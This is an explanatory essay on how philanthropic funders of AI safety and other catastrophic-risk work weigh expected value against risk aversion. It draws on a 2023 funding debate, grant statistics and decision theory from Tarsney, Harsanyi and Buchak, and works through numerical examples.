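# Risk aversion and expected value in funding work to reduce catastrophic risk

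## What do funders disagree about, and what is at stake?

Philanthropic funders who want to reduce the risk of global catastrophe support technical research, policy work, training programmes and public campaigns. Much of the recent debate about how to do this well concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Funders in this field can rarely tell whether a grant worked, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is little evidence of what prevented it. Some projects could also make matters worse, for instance by provoking opposition to a good policy. Funders therefore disagree about how much risk to take, and they often conflate how much good to demand for each dollar with how much possible harm to accept.

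### The 2023 discussion

In 2023 Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, announced on Facebook a programme that would show each application to a network of more than 50 funders. To encourage people a funder had turned down, Woods argued that assessment is noisy and good funders make mistakes, so one refusal is weak evidence against a project. The replies grew into an argument about funding policy, and a participant, Akash, copied parts of it into a forum post, *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*.

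Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, accepted the point about noise but concluded that even a harmful project will eventually get funded if its founders ask enough funders. She had seen many rejected applications in longtermist grantmaking, which aims to improve the far future. A substantial fraction of them, though very far from all, seemed "harmful in expectation", meaning that the harm outweighed the good when each outcome was weighted by its probability.

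Caleb Parikh, the executive director of EA Funds, a group of funds in the effective altruism community, asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to find funding in the past year. Parikh thought existing funders' bar was already low enough that much of what they turned down was net negative in their own judgment or had little upside.

Woods replied that many projects get only part of the money they need, and that big funders will often be wrong. Startup investors also miss good opportunities, and they find out years later how their bets turned out, while people in AI safety cannot agree on whether some of the field's best-known figures have done more good than harm. Woods thought that keeping a proposal from other funders would require being very confident that it was bad, and that nobody should be that confident in such an uncertain field. Woods guessed that a majority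 of 100 informed, well-meaning people would rarely think a project was net negative.

Others distrusted the argument from harm because of who was making it. A participant named Larissa thought people used it to concentrate decisions in a small group whose record did not justify that trust. Another, Kerry, pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and wanted to tell donors about the risk of harm and let them decide.

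No one in the exchange gave figures. Zabel and Parikh had seen applications that outsiders had not, which gives their impressions some weight, but they named no cases, and Woods's 100 people were hypothetical. The rejected applications may also have been more mixed in quality than either side suggested. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, said that some were "confidently net positive" and would have won funding a year earlier, when the bar was lower. He also thought that it would be reasonable to spend about $1 billion a year, which was several times the rate at the time. Akash suspected that the bar was a smaller problem than the lack of active searching, since many people with fundable ideas never think to apply.

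In the comments under Akash's post, one commenter took the cautious side, arguing that when large funders reject projects, they consider mainly whether the impact would be good or bad and do little "penny-pinching". The commenter added that funders may give a project less than it could use because the ratio of risk to benefit rises as the project grows. A second commenter agreed but wanted the field to turn to advocacy for slowing or halting AI development. Because little time was left, this commenter argued, funders should lower their bar for funding and worry less about downside risks, especially if only months remained to win a moratorium.

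The first commenter answered that risk aversion should depend on how much good or harm the grantees might do. Work by experts on safety standards, or on controlling access to computing power, could do a lot of good if its aims were specific, achievable and verifiable. A loud campaign by people who knew little of the context could provoke opposition and spoil later, better efforts. The second commenter asked how much later those efforts would come.

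A warning about spoiling later work matters only if there is time for later work, but urgency alone does not make a clumsy campaign helpful. The cautious commenter had also worried that many weak projects, each too small to notice, could together do harm by lowering the field's standards and feeding hype about AI. A later essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, rejects the related worry that fast growth dilutes the field. It argues that research grants and advanced training programmes can keep their standards high, and that a larger field would probably achieve more even if the average researcher were less able.

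The exchange raises three questions. How much risk of failure and of harm should a funder accept for a chance at a large gain? Do funders usually reject projects because the projects would do harm, or because they would do too little good for the money? Do short timelines justify changing how much funders pay for a given amount of good, or how much risk they accept?

### The terms

Suppose a group asks for $100,000 to campaign for a law on AI safety testing. The funder estimates a 10% chance that the campaign succeeds and does 100 units of good, a 5% chance that it provokes a backlash and does 60 units of harm, and an 85% chance that it changes nothing. The grant's expected value is then (0.10 × 100) − (0.05 × 60) = 7 units of good. The funder could instead use the $100,000 to pay for a textbook that is certain to do 6 units of good.

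| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability | The campaign's is 7 units |
| Risk-neutral | Ranking options by expected value alone, however widely the outcomes are spread | A risk-neutral funder picks the campaign (7) over the textbook (6) |
| Outcome risk aversion | Giving extra weight to the worse ways the world as a whole might turn out | Of two projects with equal expected value, a funder picks the one that helps if AI goes badly over the one that helps if it goes well |
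| Difference-making risk aversion | Giving extra weight to the chance that one's own grant achieves nothing or does harm | A funder picks the textbook because the campaign will probably change nothing |
| Downside risk | The chance that a grant leaves the world worse than no grant would have, as distinct from the chance that it achieves nothing | The campaign's is 5%; the 85% chance of no effect does not count towards it |
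| Sign of expected impact | Whether a grant's expected effect, leaving its cost aside, is positive or negative | The campaign's is positive, but would be negative (−2 units) if the chance of backlash were 20% |
| Sign uncertainty | Serious doubt about whether an effect would be good or bad | Advisers put the chance of backlash anywhere between 5% and 20% |
| Funding bar | The least expected impact per extra dollar that a funder will accept | A bar of 10 units per $100,000 rules the campaign out |
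| Harm tolerance | The chance and size of harm that a funder will accept for a given possible gain | A funder accepts the campaign with a 5% chance of backlash and would refuse it at 8% |
| Hits-based giving | Funding many projects likely to fail because a few large successes can pay for the rest | A funder backs 20 such campaigns and expects about two to succeed |
| Unilateralist's curse | The tendency of harmful projects to go ahead when any one of several independent actors can start them | Nine funders turn down a harmful project and a tenth, misjudging it, pays |
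| Short timelines | The view that AI able to transform the world, or to automate AI research, will arrive within a few years | In late 2026 a forecaster expects automated AI research by 2028 |
| Leverage | How much good a given resource does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one | $1 million for emergency planning does much if such AI is two years away and little if it is thirty |

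A funder can change its funding bar without changing how much risk of harm it tolerates. If it lowers the bar from 10 units per $100,000 to 5, the campaign will meet the bar, but the funder will still refuse it under a rule against any grant with more than a 2% chance of serious harm. Another funder may accept a 5% chance of backlash but refuse the campaign because 7 units is too little for the money. The commenter who wanted a lower bar and less worry about harm was therefore making two proposals, and an argument for one need not support the other.

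Zabel's remark does not depend on risk aversion, because a risk-neutral funder would also refuse a project with negative expected impact, however little it cost. Zabel and Woods could have the same attitude to risk and still disagree, because their dispute was largely over whether anyone can estimate the sign of a project's expected impact well enough to act on it.

Hits-based giving needs similar care, because even a funder who accepts frequent failure has good reason to worry about the harm that failed projects might do. *Hits or misses based giving* describes a case in which 100 groups try 100 projects, and three or four succeed by enough to make up for the rest, which have little or no impact. If four successes each do 100 units of good and the 96 failures do nothing, the total is 400 units. But if each failure does 5 units of harm, the failures together do 480 units of harm, and the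 programme is worse than doing nothing.

### The funders and their money

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, where Zabel worked when it was called Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's writer, so the guide is well informed about Coefficient but not independent of it.

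The other funders in the 2023 argument were far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws mainly on the fortune of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was the second largest. It spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $13 million in its first round of 2023, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, makes many small grants. *April 2023*, a payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), counted 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, totaling $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each. The fund accepted half of the applications it seriously considered, or 37.4% when those it dismissed at first sight are included.

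*Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reports that the fund's managers, unsure of their future income, had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared their bar. The managers thought these projects were worth funding, so cost as well as sign determined which ones went ahead. This fits Larsen's account of good grants going unfunded better than it fits the claim that funders look mainly at sign, although that claim was about the largest funders, which did not include the Long-Term Future Fund.

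By 2026 the shortage had shifted from money to staff. Coefficient's grantmakers routinely report that they have too few people to give more, and 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other major funders. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Nan Ransohoff estimates that staff of Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once the two companies go public. By comparison, the guide's best guess at all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 is under $5 billion.

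Growth on this scale increases the harm a mistaken policy could do in either direction. Too much caution would leave money idle while AI advances. In 2023, a reader of the LessWrong copy of the transcript, *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, feared that many resources would remain unspent until it was too late. Too little caution can lead funders to support harmful work. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants they now saw as harmful, including grants for advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

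### How funders assess a grant

Grantmakers find candidates by publishing requests for proposals, one of which may bring in 500 projects, and by going to conferences, approaching researchers, and looking for founders to carry out the grantmakers' own ideas. They then judge the plan and the people, check the applicants' account with former colleagues or neutral experts, and write a case for the grant, usually for a senior colleague to approve. They can limit how much money they risk by funding only part of the work or by promising more once the grantee reaches a milestone.

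Funders of AI safety work rarely calculate cost-effectiveness in full. 80,000 Hours describes them using rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar past grants. Rough arithmetic helps with narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress. Funders can calculate more in some other causes. In its work on global health and wellbeing, Coefficient aims for each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it does not apply that multiplier to AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who heads the research training programme MATS, gives a reason for the difference: nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and measurable proxies may be badly misleading. AI safety funders therefore set their bar mostly by comparing grants with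 one another, and they cannot directly measure the units used in the example above.

Judgements of people are no easier to put into numbers. The guide gives an example that combines a few real cases, in which an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates, but they have since had anger-management training and seem to get on with their present team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to mark the proposal down for that risk, and how to monitor the project if it goes ahead. *What's wrong with grantmaking* attributes part of the difficulty to the way applications are usually structured, which makes the grantmaker judge a diagnosis of what the field needs, a project to meet that need and the person who would run it, all at once. A proposal can therefore be refused because either the idea or the founder is unsuitable, even if the other is good.

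Funders also differ in how much risk they tell their donors to expect. EA Funds gives each of its funds a risk profile so that donors can choose a level they are comfortable with. The profiles are broad, and fund managers may make grants outside them.

Because their time is limited, grantmakers may refuse a project without knowing whether it would help or harm. Another commenter on *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* described a simplified model in which a grantmaker estimates a project's value with a range around it, narrows the range through further study, and stops once the whole range lies below the bar for funding. If the bar is 10 units and the range after a few hours runs from −6 to 8, the grantmaker should refuse, and further study would waste time, even though the range includes both benefit and harm. Warning other funders that the project was harmful would take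 more research and a written case, and would put the grantmaker's own reputation at risk, for a project the grantmaker had already ruled out.

The same commenter noted that it is much easier to be confident that about a quarter of all applications are harmful than that a particular one is, after a quick look. Zabel could therefore be right about the overall share, and Woods could be right to doubt many of the judgments about individual applications. A second funder who hears only that the first rejected a project learns that it probably fell below the first funder's bar, but learns very little about whether it would do harm.

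## Why would a funder aim at expected value?

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on either of two grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, called two such grants equally promising, since each prevents 500 deaths in expectation. Many people would choose the certain 500, so a defender of expected value has to explain why a 90% chance of preventing no deaths should not deter a funder.

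### Averaging over many grants

A funder who makes many risky grants is unlikely to see them all fail. If ten grants each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With fifty grants it is 99.5%.

The law of large numbers supports a stronger claim, which *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) calls the long-run argument. As the number of independent choices grows without limit, the chance that maximising expected value beats any given alternative rule approaches certainty. To see how quickly this happens, suppose the risky grant would prevent 10,000 deaths if it succeeded, for an expected value of 1,000, while the safe grant still prevents 500.

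| Number of grants | Deaths the safe grants prevent | Successes the risky grants need to beat that | Chance that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1 | 65% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 3 | 89% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 6 | 94% |

A funder who makes ten risky grants has about a one-in-three chance of doing worse than a cautious rival, even if the risky grants have twice the expected value. Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail, partly because they assume an infinite series of choices and everyone faces a finite one. It is also unclear why someone who will make only a few choices should act as though they would make many. The long-run argument has more practical force for a large funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025.

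But 200 grants aren't independent bets if they rest on the same assumption. Suppose fifty grants fund one approach to making AI safe, and they all succeed if the approach works on very powerful systems and all fail if it doesn't. If the approach has a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 10%, whether there are ten grants or fifty. It helps only a little if grants can also fail individually when the approach works. If the approach has a 20% chance of working, and each grant then has an even chance of success, each grant has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success can't exceed 20%, however many grants there are.

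In all these cases the funder expects five successes from fifty grants, so a risk-neutral funder objects to the link only if successes overlap, because five teams that find the same solution do less good than five teams that solve different problems. Coefficient Giving describes its approach to AI as diversified, saying it has no single theory of how to make the technology go well and prefers work that looks useful across many possible futures.

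### What consistency requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument for maximizing expected utility that doesn't rely on results averaging out over many gambles. They started from axioms about how a consistent person ranks gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and their rankings never form a circle. If they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble with A and C as its possible outcomes is exactly as good to them as B. And if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and any third option to a coin toss between B and that same option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms behaves as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

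Tarsney explains that a funder who cares only about saving lives, counts every life equally and always prefers to save more can satisfy the axioms by maximising the expectation of any function that rises with the number saved. The theorem therefore does not require a consistent funder to maximise the expected number of lives saved. For example, if a funder's utility is the square root of lives saved, saving 500 lives for certain has an expected utility of 22.4 and a 10% chance of saving 5,000 has 7.1. This funder would choose the gamble only if it could save more than 50,000. A funder whose utility is the square of lives saved would be equally consistent but would strongly prefer the original gamble.

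The axioms even permit a funder to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Some decision theorists would say that the objection to this choice has to come from ethics rather than decision theory. Either way, the case for risk neutrality about lives saved needs a premise beyond the axioms.

Tarsney suggests that the most natural argument for aiming at expected value is a result like the one John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi imagined a planner and a group of affected people whose preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. If the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of those people's expected utilities. Suppose that 5,000 people are at risk, and that the safe grant will save 500 of them at random. Each person has a 10% chance of being saved whichever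 grant the funder makes, so none of them has a reason to prefer the safe one. A funder who insists on the safe grant must be serving something other than their individual interests, such as its own wish to have saved somebody.

This seems a better argument for neutrality about lives than the long-run argument or the axioms alone. It is less compelling when people already know who would benefit, and it is hard to extend to future generations, whose existence may depend on the choice. One can also reject an axiom, as risk-weighted theories do. The philosopher Lara Buchak applies these theories to donations in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*.

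### Money and the good it does

Most people have good reason to be careful with their own money, because losing the means to meet basic needs hurts far more than a second mansion helps. Tomasik (2013) argues that this reason mostly doesn't apply when the money is for others, since sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one. A typical donor also gives little compared with what a large charity spends, so the donor's last dollar does about as much good as the first. Tomasik gives the example of Vegan Outreach, which had a budget of about $1 million and could probably have spent a few hundred thousand dollars more almost as effectively, even though it had presumably hired its best people and leafleted the best schools first.

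Returns fall much faster in other cases. The first money a new charity receives can decide whether it exists, and later money matters less. For very large sums, Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because it had taken years to find even a few outstanding charities and a billionaire would need hundreds.

With those numbers, someone can be cautious with money and still risk-neutral about good done. Suppose a donor can exchange $1 million for a 1-in-500 chance of $1 billion. The donor's expected wealth doubles, to $2 million. But if $1 billion does only 400 times as much good as $1 million, the expected good falls by a fifth, and a donor who cares only about expected good should refuse. *Risk aversion*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, distinguishes this kind of caution from risk aversion in the pure sense, which means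 preferring safety even when the outcomes are already measured in whatever the person values.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, began *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) with the small-donor argument and then found a fault in it. People give roughly in proportion to their income, and investors tend to hold similar assets, so when one donor loses 10% in a year, the others usually do too. How risk-averse a donor should be therefore depends on how quickly returns fall for the whole cause, and hardly at all on the size of that donor's share. Tomasik illustrates this with a charity that does 1 unit of good per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. While the charity has $110 million, a small donor's money does 0.9 units per dollar however much the donor gives. If a crash cuts the charity's income to $90 million, each dollar does 1 unit. A donor who lost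 their savings in the same crash would have less to give when each dollar does more good.

Neither writer thought this called for much caution. Christiano assumed logarithmic returns, where each doubling of money adds the same amount of good. He considered this fairly conservative for altruistic projects, and calculated that risky investments were still worth holding. The small-donor argument also still applies to risks that other donors do not share, such as founding one's own company. Tomasik suggests for this reason that two altruists join different start-ups. If each company has a 3% chance of paying $10 million, and money beyond the first $10 million would be worth much less, splitting up nearly doubles the chance that the cause gets $10 million.

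People still disagree about how fast returns fall for a whole cause. Philip Trammell's *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023) favours more caution than altruists usually recommend. One commenter on it objected that charity can always move on to another person in need, so its returns should fall more slowly than an individual's. Another accepted this for global poverty but was unsure about other causes. Returns seem likely to fall faster for work on catastrophic risk, since it depends on a limited supply of able people. Wiblin (2022), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, similarly wrote in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that returns fall sooner in niche causes such as longtermism than in global poverty, especially when donors give billions. He was correcting an earlier summary of the views of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had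 collapsed that month. Donors to AI safety may be especially likely to gain and lose money together, because much of their wealth depends on AI companies.

All of this affects how a funder invests and divides its budget. But it gives no reason to prefer saving 500 lives for certain to a 10% chance of saving 5,000, because those outcomes are already measured in lives. A large risk-neutral funder will still support many projects, because the best use of the first $100,000 may not be the best use of the next, and because trying several new charities shows which of them work. A varied list of grants is therefore poor evidence that a funder is risk-averse.

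### Hits-based giving and the MATS grant

In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he suspected much of the best philanthropy works like venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and that he was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One of his examples is the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

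An idea with strong evidence and wide expert support has usually attracted money already, so a philanthropist who insists on both will mostly find projects that others already fund. Philanthropists also don't need to make a profit or justify each decision to a wide audience, so they can back ideas that governments and investors avoid. Karnofsky therefore declined to require strong evidence, a high probability of success or expert agreement before making a grant. In the essay, he asks instead for deep knowledge of the field and a look at how much good a project could do at best and how much damage at worst.

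A funder can choose grants that will probably fail without having a taste for risk, if it believes that the grants with the highest expected value tend to be unlikely to succeed. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the 2016 essay, disclaims any inherent preference for high or low risk. It also gives practical reasons to favour safer grants. The organisation suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets can have real downsides. If the risky grant's true chance of success is 6% rather than 10%, it prevents 300 deaths in expectation and the safe grant is clearly better. Such errors are likely to be largest for speculative projects, where there is the least evidence to correct them. A funder can therefore mark these projects down to improve its estimates of expected value, without being averse to risk.

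Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, uses the research training programme MATS as an example from AI safety. His letter describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when what became MATS was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. They wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

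In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) cites the same grant as evidence that grantmakers have a strong record. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, concedes that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, and so gives a couple of well-known examples and asks readers to trust that there are others.

A success picked out afterwards is weak evidence about the method that produced it. Suppose one funder's speculative grants each have a 5% chance of becoming a hit and another's have a 1% chance. After 100 independent grants, the first funder has a 99% chance of at least one hit, and the second has a 63% chance, so hearing about one hit barely helps to tell them apart. A list of every small, speculative grant from the same years, with what became of each, would help much more. Even then, someone would have to judge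 how MATS would have fared without the first $250,000, and how much of its growth is due to later grants. Its alumni's jobs are also only a proxy for lower risk.

Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often the approach succeeds and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Karnofsky had acknowledged in a footnote that his historical examples might reflect survivorship bias, but argued that they did not come from a huge pool, since all of those donors would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues even before their famous gifts. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but we still don't know how many comparable gifts failed. Coefficient Giving names some disappointments of its own. Its grants for gene-drive technology against malaria have advanced the science but have not yet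 saved lives, and most of the advocacy for pandemic preparedness that it funded after COVID-19 ended without the proposed public funding.

### A bet that happens once

The long-run argument seems to fail altogether for human extinction. Suppose that all the work on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. The work then has a 99% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives, and the century can't be repeated. Grants may succeed or fail independently at their immediate aims, such as training researchers or passing a law, but most of their value depends on the same event. According to Ben West's *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* (2021), people sometimes justify avoiding speculative research by pointing to the appeal of a guaranteed small payoff.

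Harsanyi's reasoning offers a partial answer. A fall in risk from 10% to 9% improves every living person's chance of survival by one percentage point, and that benefit does not depend on repeating the bet. Tarsney's more general reply relies on the principle that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. Even risk-averse theories accept this principle, and hardly any decision theorist defends violating it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both have an even chance of paying at least $1 but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

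Taken alone, the principle gives little guidance on grants. In the table above, the grant that is certain to save 500 lives has the better chance of saving at least 500 people, but the grant with a 10% chance of saving 10,000 has the better chance of saving at least 10,000, so neither dominates. Tarsney points out that one grant can dominate the other once a funder cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total would be without the grant.

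A simplified case shows why. Suppose the value of everything else is equally likely to be any amount from zero to one million lives, and choose some level of total value, say 600,000. The safe grant lifts the total past that level only if everything else falls short by 500 or less, which has a probability of 0.05%. The risky grant succeeds 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that everything else falls short by 10,000 or less, so it lifts the total past the level with a probability of 0.1%. The risky grant has the same advantage at almost any other level. It does worse only at the lowest levels, because the assumed range ends abruptly at zero. Tarsney's result requires uncertainty that tails off gradually at the extremes, no faster than exponentially. Given such tails and a wide enough spread, the option with the higher expected value comes to dominate. A funder should then choose it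 whatever their attitude to risk, even if the bet is never repeated.

A grant with a one-in-10,000 chance of success cannot dominate the safe grant, however vast the gain, because it can raise the chance of reaching any level by at most 0.01 percentage points, while the safe grant raises it by 0.05. The cut-off in this example is one in 2,000, and it falls as the background uncertainty grows. Tarsney regards gambles below the cut-off as optional, which avoids a notorious implication of plain expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future might hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, plain expected value implies that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people.

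Whether spending on AI safety dominates a more reliable way to save lives depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. If $1 million can reliably save 500 people elsewhere, $5 billion can save 2.5 million. With background uncertainty spread over a billion lives, $5 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.25 percentage points to dominate that alternative. Nobody can yet measure whether the actual cut would be closer to one point, which would be more than enough, or to 0.01 points, which would be too little.

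The reply has other limits. Tarsney assumes that people can put precise probabilities on outcomes, which funders in this field rarely can. The background uncertainty must also be about things the grant cannot affect, such as how well past lives went or how much life exists elsewhere in the universe. But much of a funder's uncertainty about the value of the world is about how humanity's future will go, which a grant to prevent extinction is meant to change.

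Tarsney goes on to propose stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, which permits any undominated option. Nuño Sempere, in *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), calls this absurd and would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values don't work. Extinction may be such a case. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a spread of possible futures so extreme that their expected value is undefined, because the probability-weighted sum does not converge. Expected value theory alone could not then rank any real option above another. A funder who compares grants by rough estimates of lives saved avoids this problem only by leaving the most extreme futures out of the sum.

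## Can it be rational for a funder to be risk-averse?

Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a funder can be risk-averse about the number of lives saved only if each further life adds less utility than the last. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility drops one of these axioms. It allows a funder to value the thousandth life as highly as the first and still choose the safer grant, because the funder gives extra weight to the worse possible outcomes.

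### How the theory works

Take a grant with two possible results. Its expected utility is the worse value plus p times the gap between the two values, where p is the chance of the better result. Buchak replaces p with r(p):

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, because squaring shrinks small probabilities more than large ones. A 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives is then worth the same as saving 50 lives for certain (0.1² × 5,000). The risky grant would need about a 32% chance of success to match a grant certain to save 500.

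With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the value of the worst one and adds each possible gain in turn. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* uses the example of a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the day is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). The traveller is sure of at least 2, has an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and has a 40% chance of another 3. The expected utility is 2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4. Squaring the probabilities gives 2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12.

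The main evidence for such theories is a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais identified in 1953. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives a simple version. Many people would take a small benefit for certain over a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people might take a 1% chance of the large benefit over a 2% chance of the small one. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the first implies that 2% of the small benefit's utility exceeds 1% of the large benefit's, and the second implies the reverse.

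The two choices differ only in the other 98% of cases, where the person gets the small benefit in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about coin tosses, that difference must not affect which option the person prefers, but Buchak's theory allows it to. With r(p) = p², both preferences are consistent as long as the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times the small one.

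A defender of expected utility can reply that people choose the sure thing to avoid regretting its loss, and that this regret belongs in the utilities. That may excuse someone choosing for themselves, but it gives a philanthropist little excuse, since the philanthropist would feel the regret while other people would bear the losses. So a risk-averse funder needs to hold, as Buchak does, that worse possibilities deserve extra weight in their own right.

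### Caution about the world and caution about one's own grant

A funder who accepts the theory still has to decide what to apply it to. Suppose humanity either survives the century or does not, and a programme of grants raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. The table shows the value of that increase as a fraction of the difference in value between survival and extinction.

| What the funder evaluates | Risk-neutral value | Value with r(p) = p² |
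|---|---|---|
| The chance of survival rises from 80% to 81% | 0.01 | 0.81² − 0.80² = 0.0161 |
| The chance of survival rises from 30% to 31% | 0.01 | 0.31² − 0.30² = 0.0061 |
| The programme has a 1% chance of making the difference | 0.01 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |

A funder with outcome risk aversion considers how the world as a whole might turn out. If survival is likely, extinction is among the worst possibilities, and the funder will pay 61% more than a risk-neutral funder to make it less likely. If extinction is likely, survival is the lucky result, and the same funder will pay 39% less than a risk-neutral one. With this risk function, the change comes when the probability of extinction is 50%. Outcome risk aversion therefore gives someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity less reason to try to prevent it than someone who thinks the danger is real but unlikely.

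A funder with difference-making risk aversion considers only the difference the programme makes. Because the programme has a 99% chance of changing nothing, this funder values it at a hundredth of what a risk-neutral funder would. If survival starts at 80%, a funder who applies the same risk function to overall outcomes values the programme 161 times as much as the difference-making funder does. We therefore can't tell whether a risk-averse funder should pay for prevention without knowing which kind of risk aversion is meant.

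Buchak compares three ways to spend the same money. The first lowers the chance of a disaster, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. The second brings a small, sure benefit, such as protecting people from malaria with bed nets. The third raises the chance of something wonderful, such as settling other planets. In Buchak's model, the disaster is worth −100, the ordinary future 0 and the wonderful one 100, and each programme adds one unit of expected value. If the disaster and the wonderful future each start with a 10% chance, a risk-averse funder with r(p) = p² values the first programme at 1.81 units, the second at 1.00 and the third at 0.21.

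A risk-seeking funder reverses that order, so the sure benefit ranks second for both risk-averse and risk-seeking funders. Donors often say they prefer bed nets because they dislike risk. But if the programmes have equal expected value, disliking risky outcomes for the world usually supports the insurance, so these donors must mean something else. They may dislike the possibility that their own gift will achieve nothing, or distrust the probabilities.

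### When nobody knows the probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is extra caution about options whose probabilities are unknown. Buchak models it with a rule called α-maximin. The funder calculates an option's expected value under every probability estimate that seems reasonable, then averages the highest and lowest results, giving the highest a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α. A funder with α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse.

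Suppose a campaign lowers the chance of a disaster worth −100 units by an unknown amount between zero and two percentage points. Its expected value is then between 0 and 2 units. A funder who gives the best case a weight of α = 0.25 and the worst case a weight of 0.75 values the campaign at (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 0) = 0.5 units, and so prefers a sure benefit of 1 unit. Ambiguity aversion counts equally against protection from losses (insurance) and chances of gains (lottery tickets), so it can favor bed nets over disaster prevention where risk aversion cannot. If a funder dislikes both risky outcomes and unknown probabilities, the choice between the two depends on which dislike is stronger.

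That result assumes that the uncertainty is about what the campaign does. If it is about how dangerous the world already is, ambiguity aversion can favour prevention. Suppose experts put the chance of the disaster anywhere between 5% and 50%, and a programme would cut that chance by a tenth, whatever it is. The programme is worth 5 units if the chance is 50% and 0.5 if it is 5%. A funder with α = 0.25 gives the higher estimate three-quarters of the weight and values the programme at 3.9 units, compared with 2.75 for a funder who weights the two equally. Funders of AI safety face both kinds of uncertainty.

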